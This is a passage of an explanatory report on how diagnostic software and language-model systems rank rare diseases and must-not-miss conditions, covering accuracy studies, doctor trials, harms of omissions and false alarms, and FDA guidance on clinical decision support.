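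A ranker's scores therefore cannot go into the same list as the classifier's probabilities. A ranker that outputs probabilities may have the same problem. LIRICAL multiplies likelihood ratios and gives every disease the same prior probability. When Jiang and colleagues ran it on patients with ultra-rare diseases, its probability for the leading disease was at the very top of the scale in about 80% of cases.

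The length of a disease's profile can also distort the ranking. One of Singh's scoring formulas divided the match by the number of findings in the profile. A disease with only one finding in its profile got a perfect score of 1, although it explained just one of a patient's 14 findings, while a disease that explained 12 of them got 0.625. A second formula also included the share of the patient's findings that each disease explained. It correctly ranked the disease that explained 12 findings first, with a score of 0.76, and gave the other 0.07.

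*A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* (Mao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a program called PhenoBrain with 50 specialists. PhenoBrain extracts HPO terms from Chinese hospital records and combines several methods to rank 9,260 rare diseases. The program and the specialists diagnosed 75 patients from five hospital departments. Doctors extracted the findings for this comparison by hand.

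| Right disease in the first three | All 75 patients | Paediatrics | Cardiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists with reference sources | 51.1% | 65.0% | 58.3% |
| PhenoBrain | 61.3% | 93.3% | 40.0% |

The researchers then merged each specialist's list with PhenoBrain's and ranked the diseases again. The merged lists had the right disease in the first three places for 76.8% of patients, more than either source alone, because the specialists and the program did well on different diseases. This is a good argument for merging two lists, but it was only a simulation, and no doctor saw the merged lists. The comparison also somewhat favored PhenoBrain, which considered only the rare diseases that each patient's department treats. When it considered all 9,260 rare diseases, its own top-three rate fell from 61.3% to 58.7%.

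A ranker depends on the quality of its disease profiles. Mao and colleagues found 441 diseases whose profile was identical to another disease's, so no method could separate them by findings alone. Nearly 2,000 diseases had profiles with fewer than five findings. PhenoBrain also performed poorly on all five patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Doctors diagnose ALS by inferring from examinations and tests that two groups of these cells are damaged. PhenoBrain could extract findings from the notes but could not make that inference.

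### Language models that use tools

Language models are better at interpreting free text, so some developers use them to run the search. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which combines a language model with more than 40 tools. The tools convert notes into HPO terms, search medical papers and earlier cases, and analyse genetic data. The model drafts a list of diagnoses, searches again for evidence for and against each one, and gathers more information if the evidence supports none of them. The final list has up to five diseases, with references.

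Given only HPO terms, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 57.2% of cases, averaged over its test datasets, compared with 33.4% for the best language model working alone. In a test on 163 hospital patients, it ranked the right disease first for 64.4%, while five specialists who received the same terms averaged 54.6%. The researchers started with 200 patients but excluded those whose notes the doctors thought contained too little information for a diagnosis, and a symptom checker cannot exclude such patients.

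Genetic data helped more than the choice of program. Among 168 patients, DeepRare ranked the correct diagnosis first in 39.9% of cases without DNA results and 69.1% with them. Exomiser, a ranking program that clinicians already use to find the gene responsible for a patient's disease, reached 55.9%.

Specialists also reviewed 200 cases in which DeepRare had left the right disease out of its top five. According to RARE Daily's *AI System Has Potential to Shorten Rare Disease Diagnostic Odyssey* (2026), the most common faults were giving too much weight to nonspecific symptoms and confusing similar diseases. Weighting symptoms by information content directly addresses the first fault, so a ranker's scores might deserve more influence in such a system.

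### When a disease is extremely rare

Diseases that meet the legal definition of "rare" still vary widely in how common they are, so Jiang and colleagues grouped patients by how common their disease is. They randomly sampled 2,000 of 10,374 published patient records and gave each program the patient's HPO terms but no genetic data. Of these patients, 939 had an ultra-rare disease, one that affects fewer than 10 people in a million. The less rare diseases in the table affect at least 10 in a million.

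| Program | Right disease first: less rare | Right disease first: ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small language models | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five medical language models | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| The researchers' ranker | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser | 21.2% | 13.3% |

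A hospital could run the small models on its own computers. They were at least eight times as likely to be right about the less rare diseases as about the ultra-rare ones. Part of this gap comes from a few diseases with many patients, and it shrinks to between two- and sixfold if every disease counts equally. The much larger DeepSeek models did far better on ultra-rare diseases, where their results were statistically indistinguishable from the ranker's. Reasoning seems to have helped less than the table suggests. With reasoning on, the model gave no usable answer for 90 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and those 90 were harder than average. On the cases that both versions answered, the gain from reasoning was 1.9 percentage points.

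The ranker's 25.6% is also uncertain. The same publication can supply both a patient's record and the disease profile that the ranker compares it with, which makes the match too easy. Jiang and colleagues got 25.6% after removing profile findings that came only from the patient's own publication. A stricter control reduced the figure to 5.2%, which is still higher than the weaker small models' scores but far below DeepSeek's. Exomiser was at a disadvantage because it ranks genes instead of diseases and normally uses genetic data.

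### Deciding when to trust the first suggestion

A merging step does not have to trust the second system for every patient. It could highlight a rare suggestion only when the system is most confident, for example for the top tenth of patients. Jiang and colleagues point out that this cannot work if the system has too few right answers to choose from. If it is right for a share p of patients, and the merging step highlights its first suggestion for a share c, then:

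highest possible accuracy of the highlighted suggestions = p ÷ c, up to a maximum of 100%

If a small model is right for 46 of 1,000 patients with ultra-rare diseases and the merging step highlights 100 of its suggestions, at most 46 of those can be right, even if the confidence scores pick out every correct one. Recalibration can't raise this 46% ceiling because it changes only the scores. The researchers' ranker is right for 25.6% of patients, or 256 of the 1,000, so all 100 highlighted suggestions could be right.

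A developer can also raise the ceiling by showing more names, and p then becomes the share of patients whose disease is anywhere on the list. Highlighting a tenth of patients with at least 50% accuracy was impossible for all eight small models when they showed one name, but possible for four of them when they showed five.

If the ceiling is high enough, the developer still needs a score that picks out the right suggestions. The obvious choice is the score of the leading disease, but part of that score may be the same for every disease. A patient with many recorded findings, for instance, may match a lot of profiles fairly well. For a given patient, the score of disease d is then

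score of d = b + r_d

where b is the shared part and r_d depends on the disease. Subtracting the runner-up's score from the leader's removes b:

(b + r_1) − (b + r_2) = r_1 − r_2

Three invented patients show what this subtraction gains and loses.

| Patient | Leader's score | Runner-up's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Patients A and B have the same top score, but the leading disease is much more convincing for B because no other disease scores close to it. The gap is therefore larger for B. But B and C have the same gap, although even the best profile fits C poorly. C's disease may not be in the database, and the only sign of this was the overall level of the scores, which the subtraction removed.

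On ultra-rare diseases, the ranker's first suggestion was right for 81% of the tenth of patients selected by the gap, compared with 45.8% of the tenth selected by the top score. Exomiser's first suggestion was right for 29.0% of the tenth selected by the gap, compared with 13.3% of all patients. Its top score was useless for selecting patients because too many of them had the same score.

Jiang and colleagues could not use the patient records to test whether the gap fails to detect missing diseases, because the right disease was always in the database. They used other tasks instead, such as finding the scientific abstract that bears on a claim, and deleted some of the relevant abstracts so that certain searches had no right answer. The gap was the worst of three signals at detecting these searches, though it was better than the top score at showing whether the first result was correct. The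 same probably holds for diseases, but nobody has shown it. A merging step that can return "none of these" should therefore not rely on the gap alone.

Requiring a large gap also disadvantages patients with short records. None of the 217 patients with one or two findings had a large enough gap for the ranker's suggestion to be highlighted. Yet the ranker was right for 19.4% of them, not much below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven findings. People at their first appointment would therefore rarely get a highlighted suggestion, even when it was correct.

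### Why the results differ so much

Across these studies, the share of patients for whom a program finds the right rare disease ranges from almost none to more than 90%. Much of this variation comes from the choice of patients. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) reports one model's results on easy and hard cases. Researchers gave the HPO terms and genetic variants of patients whose diagnoses were already known to o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model that searches the literature. It found the right gene and variant twice in a row for 48 of 51 patients with a variety of rare conditions.

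The team then gave the model 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve, most of them involving children. Its leads resulted in confirmed diagnoses in 18 cases (4.8%). Seven of these diagnoses had already been made elsewhere but were missing from the records, so 11 were new. At least two researchers reviewed each suggestion, and a certified laboratory confirmed every diagnosis. The search itself took about six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026), but the team did not count how many wrong leads the experts had to work through.

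A yield of 4.8% is a good result for patients whom experts had already examined, some of them for many years. It is weak evidence of how a second system would perform at a first appointment, where there are no genetic data and most people have common conditions.

Patients with a suspected but undiagnosed rare disease fall between these groups. Sendtner, Muecke and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the code*, studied 100 of them at a German centre for rare diseases. They entered each patient's questionnaire into Isabel, a diagnostic program for doctors, and compared its first ten suggestions with the conclusions of a conference of specialists. For 66 patients, none of the suggestions matched. The researchers could not find out which diagnoses later proved correct, so they measured agreement with the specialists rather than accuracy, and Isabel may sometimes have been right when the two disagreed.

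Accuracy also depends on the form of the input. DeepRare ranked the right disease first for 78% of 40 patients from published papers, which tend to describe typical cases clearly, but for only 29% of 1,875 patients from an American hospital database. Eiz AlDin and colleagues built MIMIC-RD, a set of 145 patients with confirmed rare diseases, from notes in the same database. Software extracted an average of 128 findings per patient, about ten times as many as in some earlier test sets, and many were unrelated to the rare disease. The best of five openly available language models ranked the right disease first in 20.3% of cases and in the top ten in 40.1%. Most patients whose disease the models missed had at least one finding from its profile, so the notes often contained relevant evidence among many unrelated findings.

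Some programs may also have had access to the answers. The text used to train language models can include published case reports, and a system with web access could find the report of the patient it is trying to diagnose. Jiang and colleagues point out that tests of systems such as DeepRare have not controlled for this. Using private hospital records reduces the risk, and DeepRare's 58% first-place recall on records from one Shanghai hospital suggests that its good results do not come from memorization alone.

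Two-stage systems most need to be tested on a mix of patients with rare and common conditions, but few studies include both. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did. Its program combines the outputs of several language models, and its screening stage uses information from a first appointment to estimate whether a patient has any rare disease. It flagged 77.8% of patients with a rare disease and 6.5% of the others. Of the flagged patients, 81.8% had a rare disease, a figure that is high partly because rare diseases made up 27% of the cases.

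Suppose instead that 4% of a clinic's patients have a rare disease, within the range Chen and colleagues give for the general population. Out of 10,000 patients, the program would flag 311 who have a rare disease and 624 who don't, so only a third of the flags would be right. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a few more questions, but less so if it leads to genetic testing.

RareLens also included the correct disease in its first five suggestions in 79.6% of 8,567 cases, using information from a first appointment. GPT-5, the best single model tested, did so in 72.3%. The models that RareLens combines proposed an average of 26.7 different diseases per case, so the gain came from learning how to merge their lists. RareScale used a written instruction for that step and lost many correct suggestions.

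GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro already have successors, and the improvement from small to large models on ultra-rare diseases suggests that these newer models will do better. To measure the improvement, researchers would need cases that appeared after a model's training ended, mixed with ordinary patients in the proportions found in a real clinic.

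## What omissions and false alarms do to patients and clinicians

Whether a list includes aortic dissection makes no difference to the patient if the doctor thinks of it anyway or ignores the suggestion. Researchers therefore have to measure three things separately: whether the list contains the right condition, whether it changes the doctor's decision, and whether it leaves the patient better or worse off. Most studies measure only the first. A few randomised trials measure the second, and there is very little evidence on the third.

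### A symptom checker in a hospital waiting room

*Longitudinal Changes in Diagnostic Accuracy of a Differential Diagnosis List* (Harada, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) studied a symptom checker used in the outpatient clinic of a Japanese community hospital. Patients answer about 20 questions on a tablet, and the doctor then sees a summary with ten possible diagnoses. The researchers selected 381 patients who came without an appointment and were admitted to hospital within 30 days, and checked whether the final diagnosis was among the ten.

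| Patients | Number | Final diagnosis among the ten |
|---|---|---|
| All | 381 | 45.1% |
| Common disease | 257 | 55.3% |
| Uncommon disease | 124 | 24.2% |
| Typical presentation | 298 | 53.7% |
| Atypical presentation | 83 | 14.5% |

The researchers called a disease common if its incidence was above 1 in 2,000, so many of the "uncommon" diseases were probably far more frequent than those used to test rare-disease systems. The program still left three-quarters of the uncommon diseases off its list of ten diagnoses.

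The study also left out 56 patients for whom the program produced fewer than ten diagnoses. Counting all of them as misses would lower the overall figure from 45% to 39%. The result for atypical presentations is harder to interpret, because the researchers judged each presentation from the history the program recorded. If the program never asked about a characteristic symptom, a typical case could look atypical.

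The developer said that feedback from more than 1,500 medical institutions was improving the program, but its accuracy hardly changed over three years, at 44.3%, 44.4% and 47.7%. The second year had only 72 patients and the third had 90, too few to detect a modest improvement. Harada and colleagues suspect that the feedback often lacked a reliable final diagnosis.

### Common and uncommon conditions in written cases

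In the best-known comparison of symptom checkers, Semigran and colleagues (2015) tested 23 of them on 45 written cases, 26 of common conditions and 19 of uncommon ones. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers* (Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programs put the right condition first in 34% of cases on average, ranging from 5% to 50%. A 2016 follow-up gave the same cases to doctors. The programs did better on common and less urgent conditions, while the doctors did better on uncommon and urgent ones.

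Hammoud and colleagues tested six newer programs on 400 written cases, 178 of them about less common diseases. Babylon's program completed its questions but returned no differential in 351 cases, and Buoy's did the same in 74, while Ada's always returned one. The researchers suggest that the programs may not have covered the diseases in those cases. Users can at least see when a list is empty, but they can't tell from a full list that a condition is missing.

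The most accurate program was Avey, whose developer employed the researchers. Its first five suggestions included the main diagnosis in 90.0% of cases, compared with 72.9% for three experienced doctors. But only 43.7% of the diseases on Avey's lists belonged in the reference differential, compared with 69.5% for the doctors. The researchers posted separate results for common and less common diseases online, but in the article they report only that Avey generally came first in both groups.

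### Earlier suggestions and more false ones

Ada DX, a prototype for doctors from the company behind the Ada app, shows two lists of diseases. One ranks them by probability, and the other by how well they fit the symptoms, regardless of how common they are. In *Can a decision support system accelerate rare disease diagnosis?*, Ronicke, Hirsch and colleagues (2019) tested the prototype on the records of 93 patients with rare inflammatory diseases, entering the findings visit by visit.

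The right disease was among the first five on the fit list at the first recorded visit for 33.3% of patients. For 53.8%, it was in the first five more than a month before the doctors made the diagnosis. These results are probably too favourable, because the person entering the findings could know the diagnosis and the team added 12 missing diseases to the program during the study because these patients had them.

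Ronicke and colleagues' study is one of the few on rare diseases that also counted false suggestions. They ran 1,246 of the company's own test cases through the program, which wrongly suggested one of the study's diseases in first place in 1.61% of cases and among the first five in 16.7%.

Suppose 10 of a clinic's 10,000 patients have one of these diseases and both sets of results apply there. Showing only the best fit at the first visit would identify one or two of the ten and give about 160 other patients a false suggestion. Showing five would identify about three and give nearly 1,700 others a false suggestion. The longer list would therefore find twice as many patients but produce ten times as many false suggestions. The actual number of false suggestions would be higher, because the researchers did not count those of any other rare disease.

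### What doctors write down when the list is wrong

A wrong list could mislead a doctor through anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first diagnosis that comes to mind or that somebody else suggests. It could also lead to premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis and no longer considering alternatives. Ronicke and colleagues describe premature closure as one of the most common errors in medicine.

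*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of a list directly. The researchers gave 22 doctors 16 written histories that software had taken from real patients. Half the doctors, chosen at random, also saw the software's ten suggested diagnoses for each case. The researchers had picked the cases so that exactly eight of the 16 lists contained the right diagnosis. Each doctor had two minutes per case and could write down up to three diagnoses.

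| Cases | Right with the list | Right without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among the ten | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Right diagnosis missing | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All cases | 57.4% | 56.3% |

The list seemed to help when it was right and to hurt when it was wrong, but the trial was small and either difference could be due to chance. Doctors with the list wrote down only wrong diagnoses from it in 14.8% of all their answers. Interns did this in 25.0% of their answers and the most senior doctors in 9.4%. The trial does not show how many of these errors the list caused, because the researchers did not report how often doctors without it wrote down the same wrong diagnoses.

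Taken at face value, these results mean that a list helps overall only if it contains the right diagnosis for a little over 40% of patients. The hospital program's list did so for 55.3% of patients with common diseases but only 24.2% of those with uncommon ones. At those rates, showing the list would raise doctors' accuracy by two or three percentage points for common diseases and lower it by about three for uncommon ones. These estimates are rough because the trial used common diseases and the differences it found were uncertain. Still, they suggest that a program can improve average accuracy while making doctors worse at diagnosing uncommon conditions.

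Doctors also left the right diagnosis out of their own answer 15.9% of the time when it was among the ten suggestions.

An earlier pilot trial by Schwitzguebel, Jeckelmann and colleagues (2019), *Differential Diagnosis Assessment in Ambulatory Care With an Automated Medical History–Taking Device*, studied 59 real patients with limb, back or chest wall problems. According to Harada and colleagues, the junior doctors who used the software were only slightly more accurate than it was, and they did worse in cases where the software did badly.

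### A trial of help with rare diseases

A trial of RaDaR, a language model trained to diagnose rare diseases, provides much stronger evidence that a program can change doctors' answers. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, 2026) randomly assigned 84 doctors from 28 hospitals to use either internet search alone or internet search and RaDaR. Each doctor diagnosed five cases from their own field (neurology, internal medicine or paediatrics). Seventy-six doctors completed the trial.

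| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 40 | 36 |
| Right before any help | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Right with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Wrong answers given with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

A short list of suggestions and an explanation from RaDaR raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7), and the doctors took about the same time per case.

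RaDaR reduced the number of wrong answers but made confident wrong answers more common. They made up about 60 of the 180 answers given with RaDaR (33%), compared with 39 of the 200 given without it (20%). This is worrying because a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may be less likely than an unsure one to order another test or ask a colleague.

The trial could not measure false alarms because every case was a rare disease. In an ordinary clinic, doctors would also see RaDaR's suggestions for patients with common conditions, and the trial did not measure how often doctors would wrongly accept those suggestions.

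### How long patients wait for a diagnosis

People with rare diseases wait an average of about six years after their first symptoms for the right diagnosis, according to Pankow and colleagues. In Fabry disease, treatment to replace the missing enzyme begins an average of 21 years after the first symptoms. In the meantime, patients may receive the wrong treatment and develop complications that later treatment cannot reverse.

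These delays show how much an earlier suggestion might help. They arose mostly in ordinary care without a classifier, so they are not evidence that classifiers have made the wait longer.

Chen and colleagues estimated how much time RaDaR could save by giving it the past records of 113 patients, one visit at a time. For 61% of them, the model listed the right disease before any doctor at the hospital had recorded a suspicion of it. The average lead was 1.9 months. These patients had waited an average of 46 months between their first symptoms and that suspicion, so the model would have saved about 4% of the wait.

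Most of the wait, about 40 months, came before the patients reached the specialist hospitals in the study. Chen and colleagues point out that the model might save more time if doctors used it earlier, which is plausible, though early records contain less information. Nobody acted on the model's suggestions, so the 1.9 months is a possible gain that would depend on doctors believing the suggestions and ordering the right tests.

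### Has an omission from a list harmed anyone?

A delay in diagnosing a dissection becomes dangerous within hours rather than years. The closest study of harm from such delays is *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* (Kawamura, Harada and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed 146 patients at the same Japanese hospital who had used the tablet system and had an unplanned admission within 14 days. At least two doctors read each record and judged whether the first visit had involved a diagnostic error.

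There were 16 errors. The error rate was 15.9% when the final diagnosis was missing from the list and 7.2% when it was there. We would expect this difference if omissions mislead doctors, but with so few errors it could easily be due to chance. Difficult cases could also produce it, because a patient with vague symptoms is hard for both the program and the doctor to diagnose.

None of the errors caused death or permanent harm. Fourteen may have caused temporary harm, and in 12 of those the patient needed to be admitted to hospital or stay longer. All 16 patients had diseases that the researchers classed as common, so the study provides no example of harm from omitting a rare one.

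One case shows how hard it is to tell whether the list of possible diagnoses caused a misdiagnosis. A 77-year-old woman came in with palpitations, and the doctor diagnosed heart failure. Two days later, doctors found that she actually had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The list had omitted pulmonary embolism and ranked heart failure tenth. The doctor may have taken the diagnosis from the list or reached it without reading as far as the tenth entry.

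In five of the 16 errors, the doctor missed the right diagnosis even though it was on the list. In three of those five, it was ranked eighth or lower.

For the public, advice on where to seek care may matter more than the list of possible conditions. A symptom checker that sends everyone with sudden chest pain to hospital protects a patient with a dissection even if it cannot name the condition. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reviewed ten studies and found that this advice, known as triage, was usually more accurate than the diagnoses. In two studies covering many conditions, programs gave the right advice in 80% and 63% of emergencies. In a study of eye conditions, a program did so in only 39% of emergencies.

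Wallace and colleagues also mention allegations that Babylon's checker misinterpreted heart attacks as panic attacks. The allegations came from media reports and do not establish that a patient followed the advice and was harmed. Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues had earlier reviewed 27 studies in *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (2019) and judged the evidence on patient safety to be weak. None of this research traces a serious injury or death to a classifier's omission of a rare condition.

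Harm from leaving a condition off the list would be very hard to detect, so a lack of reported harm is weak reassurance. Suppose doctors miss 20% of aortic dissections when the classifier lists the condition and 30% when it does not. A trial would need about 290 dissections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one in 500 people with chest pain has a dissection, the trial would have to enroll about 290,000 patients. Reviewing every missed dissection at hospitals that use a classifier would be more practical. Reviewers could record what the list contained, whether the doctor opened it and which diagnosis the doctor wrote down first.

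### Needless tests and trips to hospital

The case against listing more rare conditions also rests on plausible harms that few researchers have measured. A doctor who sees "aortic dissection" on a list may order a scan, which exposes the patient to radiation and occupies a scanner that another patient needs. Ronicke and colleagues acknowledge that programs like Ada DX could modestly increase unnecessary procedures, but say they do not know how false suggestions would affect costs, safety or patients' health.

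A warning can send a member of the public to more urgent care than they need, which is called over-triage. Chambers and colleagues found that programs tended to be more cautious than health professionals. In the two broad studies that Wallace and colleagues reviewed, programs gave the right advice in only 55% and 30% of less urgent cases. Someone who goes to an emergency department unnecessarily may come to no harm, but other patients then wait longer.

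Some people need prompting to seek care. *The potential of virtual triage AI to improve early detection* examined 12,000 interviews from an online triage service. Among users who reported symptoms of five life-threatening conditions, 53.5% had not planned to seek urgent care and 33.5% had not planned to seek any care. The diagnoses were not confirmed, and some users may have answered the question about their plans without much thought. But making the program less cautious to avoid worrying users could lead some of these people to stay home.

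### Anxiety and confusion

Research on how people react to alarming lists is mixed. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* includes interviews with people who had used symptom checkers or ChatGPT to decide how urgently someone needed care. Some were confused by a long list of very different diagnoses and chose to see a doctor quickly to settle the matter. One had been fairly sure the problem was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first.

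In another set of interviews, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, people often found AI calming compared with web searches, which had led them to imagine catastrophes. Others who usually avoided doctors said that using AI had prompted them to see one. These findings are compatible with the earlier interviews, where the trouble came from long or frightening lists, because people here valued explanations that put the risks in proportion. A warning about dissection might cause less alarm if the program also shows how unlikely it is and which symptoms would make it more likely.

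Most of this evidence concerns what people say they would do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that studies of whether people follow a chatbot's advice relied largely on intentions. An exception is a study by Cotte and colleagues, which compared patients' plans with the care they actually sought. Cheng (2026) summarizes it in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment...* and reports that a symptom checker reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. This is evidence against the idea that symptom checkers mainly frighten people into going to hospital, but it does not isolate the effect of listing a rare condition.

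### Warnings that readers learn to ignore

People may stop reading a warning that appears for every patient, just as they may stop reading a fixed must-not-miss list. The studies of diagnostic lists described here did not measure how attention changes over months of use, but the chest-pain example shows why such changes matter.

Suppose a doctor sees 500 people with chest pain a year, one of whom has a dissection. If the program lists dissection only for patients with tearing pain, the doctor sees the warning about five times a year, and it is correct slightly more than once every two years. Listing dissection for every patient would include the one case each year, but the doctor would see 500 warnings.

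Across all 10,000 patients, the selective rule lists 12 dissections and the universal rule lists all 20. If doctors acted on 95% of correct warnings when warnings were rare, they would catch about 11 dissections under the selective rule. To catch as many under the universal rule, they would have to act on at least 57% of correct warnings. At 40%, they would catch only eight and would read 9,885 more needless warnings than under the selective rule. A developer who wants to list a condition for everyone should therefore test whether doctors still respond to the warnings after several months.

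### Ranked lists and single answers in US guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, non-binding guidance issued on 29 January 2026, explains when software that advises health professionals does not count as a device. Among other conditions, the software must support the professional's judgment without replacing it, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation.

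A ranked list of possible diagnoses can meet these conditions. A single answer normally does not, but FDA says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In one of its examples, a program produces a differential from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and may show one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

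This is more permissive than the 2022 version, which stated clearly that software giving a single output instead of a list of options was a device, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. FDA has removed that wording. The law firm Covington notes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that FDA does not define how developers should decide whether a single recommendation is clinically appropriate.

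The gap matters for must-not-miss conditions. In the chest-pain example, a patient without tearing pain has a 0.08% chance of dissection, which many people would call highly improbable. A developer could use that to justify leaving dissection out, although missing it may be harmful enough to keep it on the list. The top-choice rule would still not qualify for most of these patients, because muscle strain has a probability of only about 60% and reflux about 30%.

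Under the guidance, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also remains a device, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. This would probably include a program that helps an emergency department decide whom to scan for dissection. Software that advises patients or caregivers is a device too, so an online symptom checker cannot use the exemption for professionals. FDA may, however, choose not to enforce the rules for some lower-risk products.

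The FDA cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a program's suggestion. It warns that people may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software did not prompt them. An omission from the list could harm a patient through the second error, if the doctor takes the absence of dissection to mean it need not be considered.

### What developers should disclose

The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the program's intended patients, the data behind it, and its test results. The description should let a healthcare professional judge whether the data, including the disease conditions covered, represent their own patients. It should identify groups for which the program's performance is untested or varies widely. The program should also point out missing information about the individual patient.

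These recommendations would reveal some gaps, but a doctor also needs to know which conditions the program cannot name. Wallace and colleagues call for developers to explain which conditions and patient populations their software covers. Thousands of diseases may be uncovered, so a developer could instead publish every condition the program can name and show the important gaps for each complaint next to the results. For each condition, the developer should also report how many test patients had it, how many of those patients had it on their list, and how often it was listed for patients without it.

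For the chest-pain program with a 1% threshold for dissection, the notice to doctors could read:

"This program can list muscle strain, reflux, coronary disease and aortic dissection, but not a blood clot in the lungs or a collapsed lung. In a test on 10,000 patients, it listed dissection for 12 of the 20 who had it and for 95 who did not have it. It missed all eight dissection patients who did not report sudden tearing pain. The absence of dissection from this list does not rule it out."
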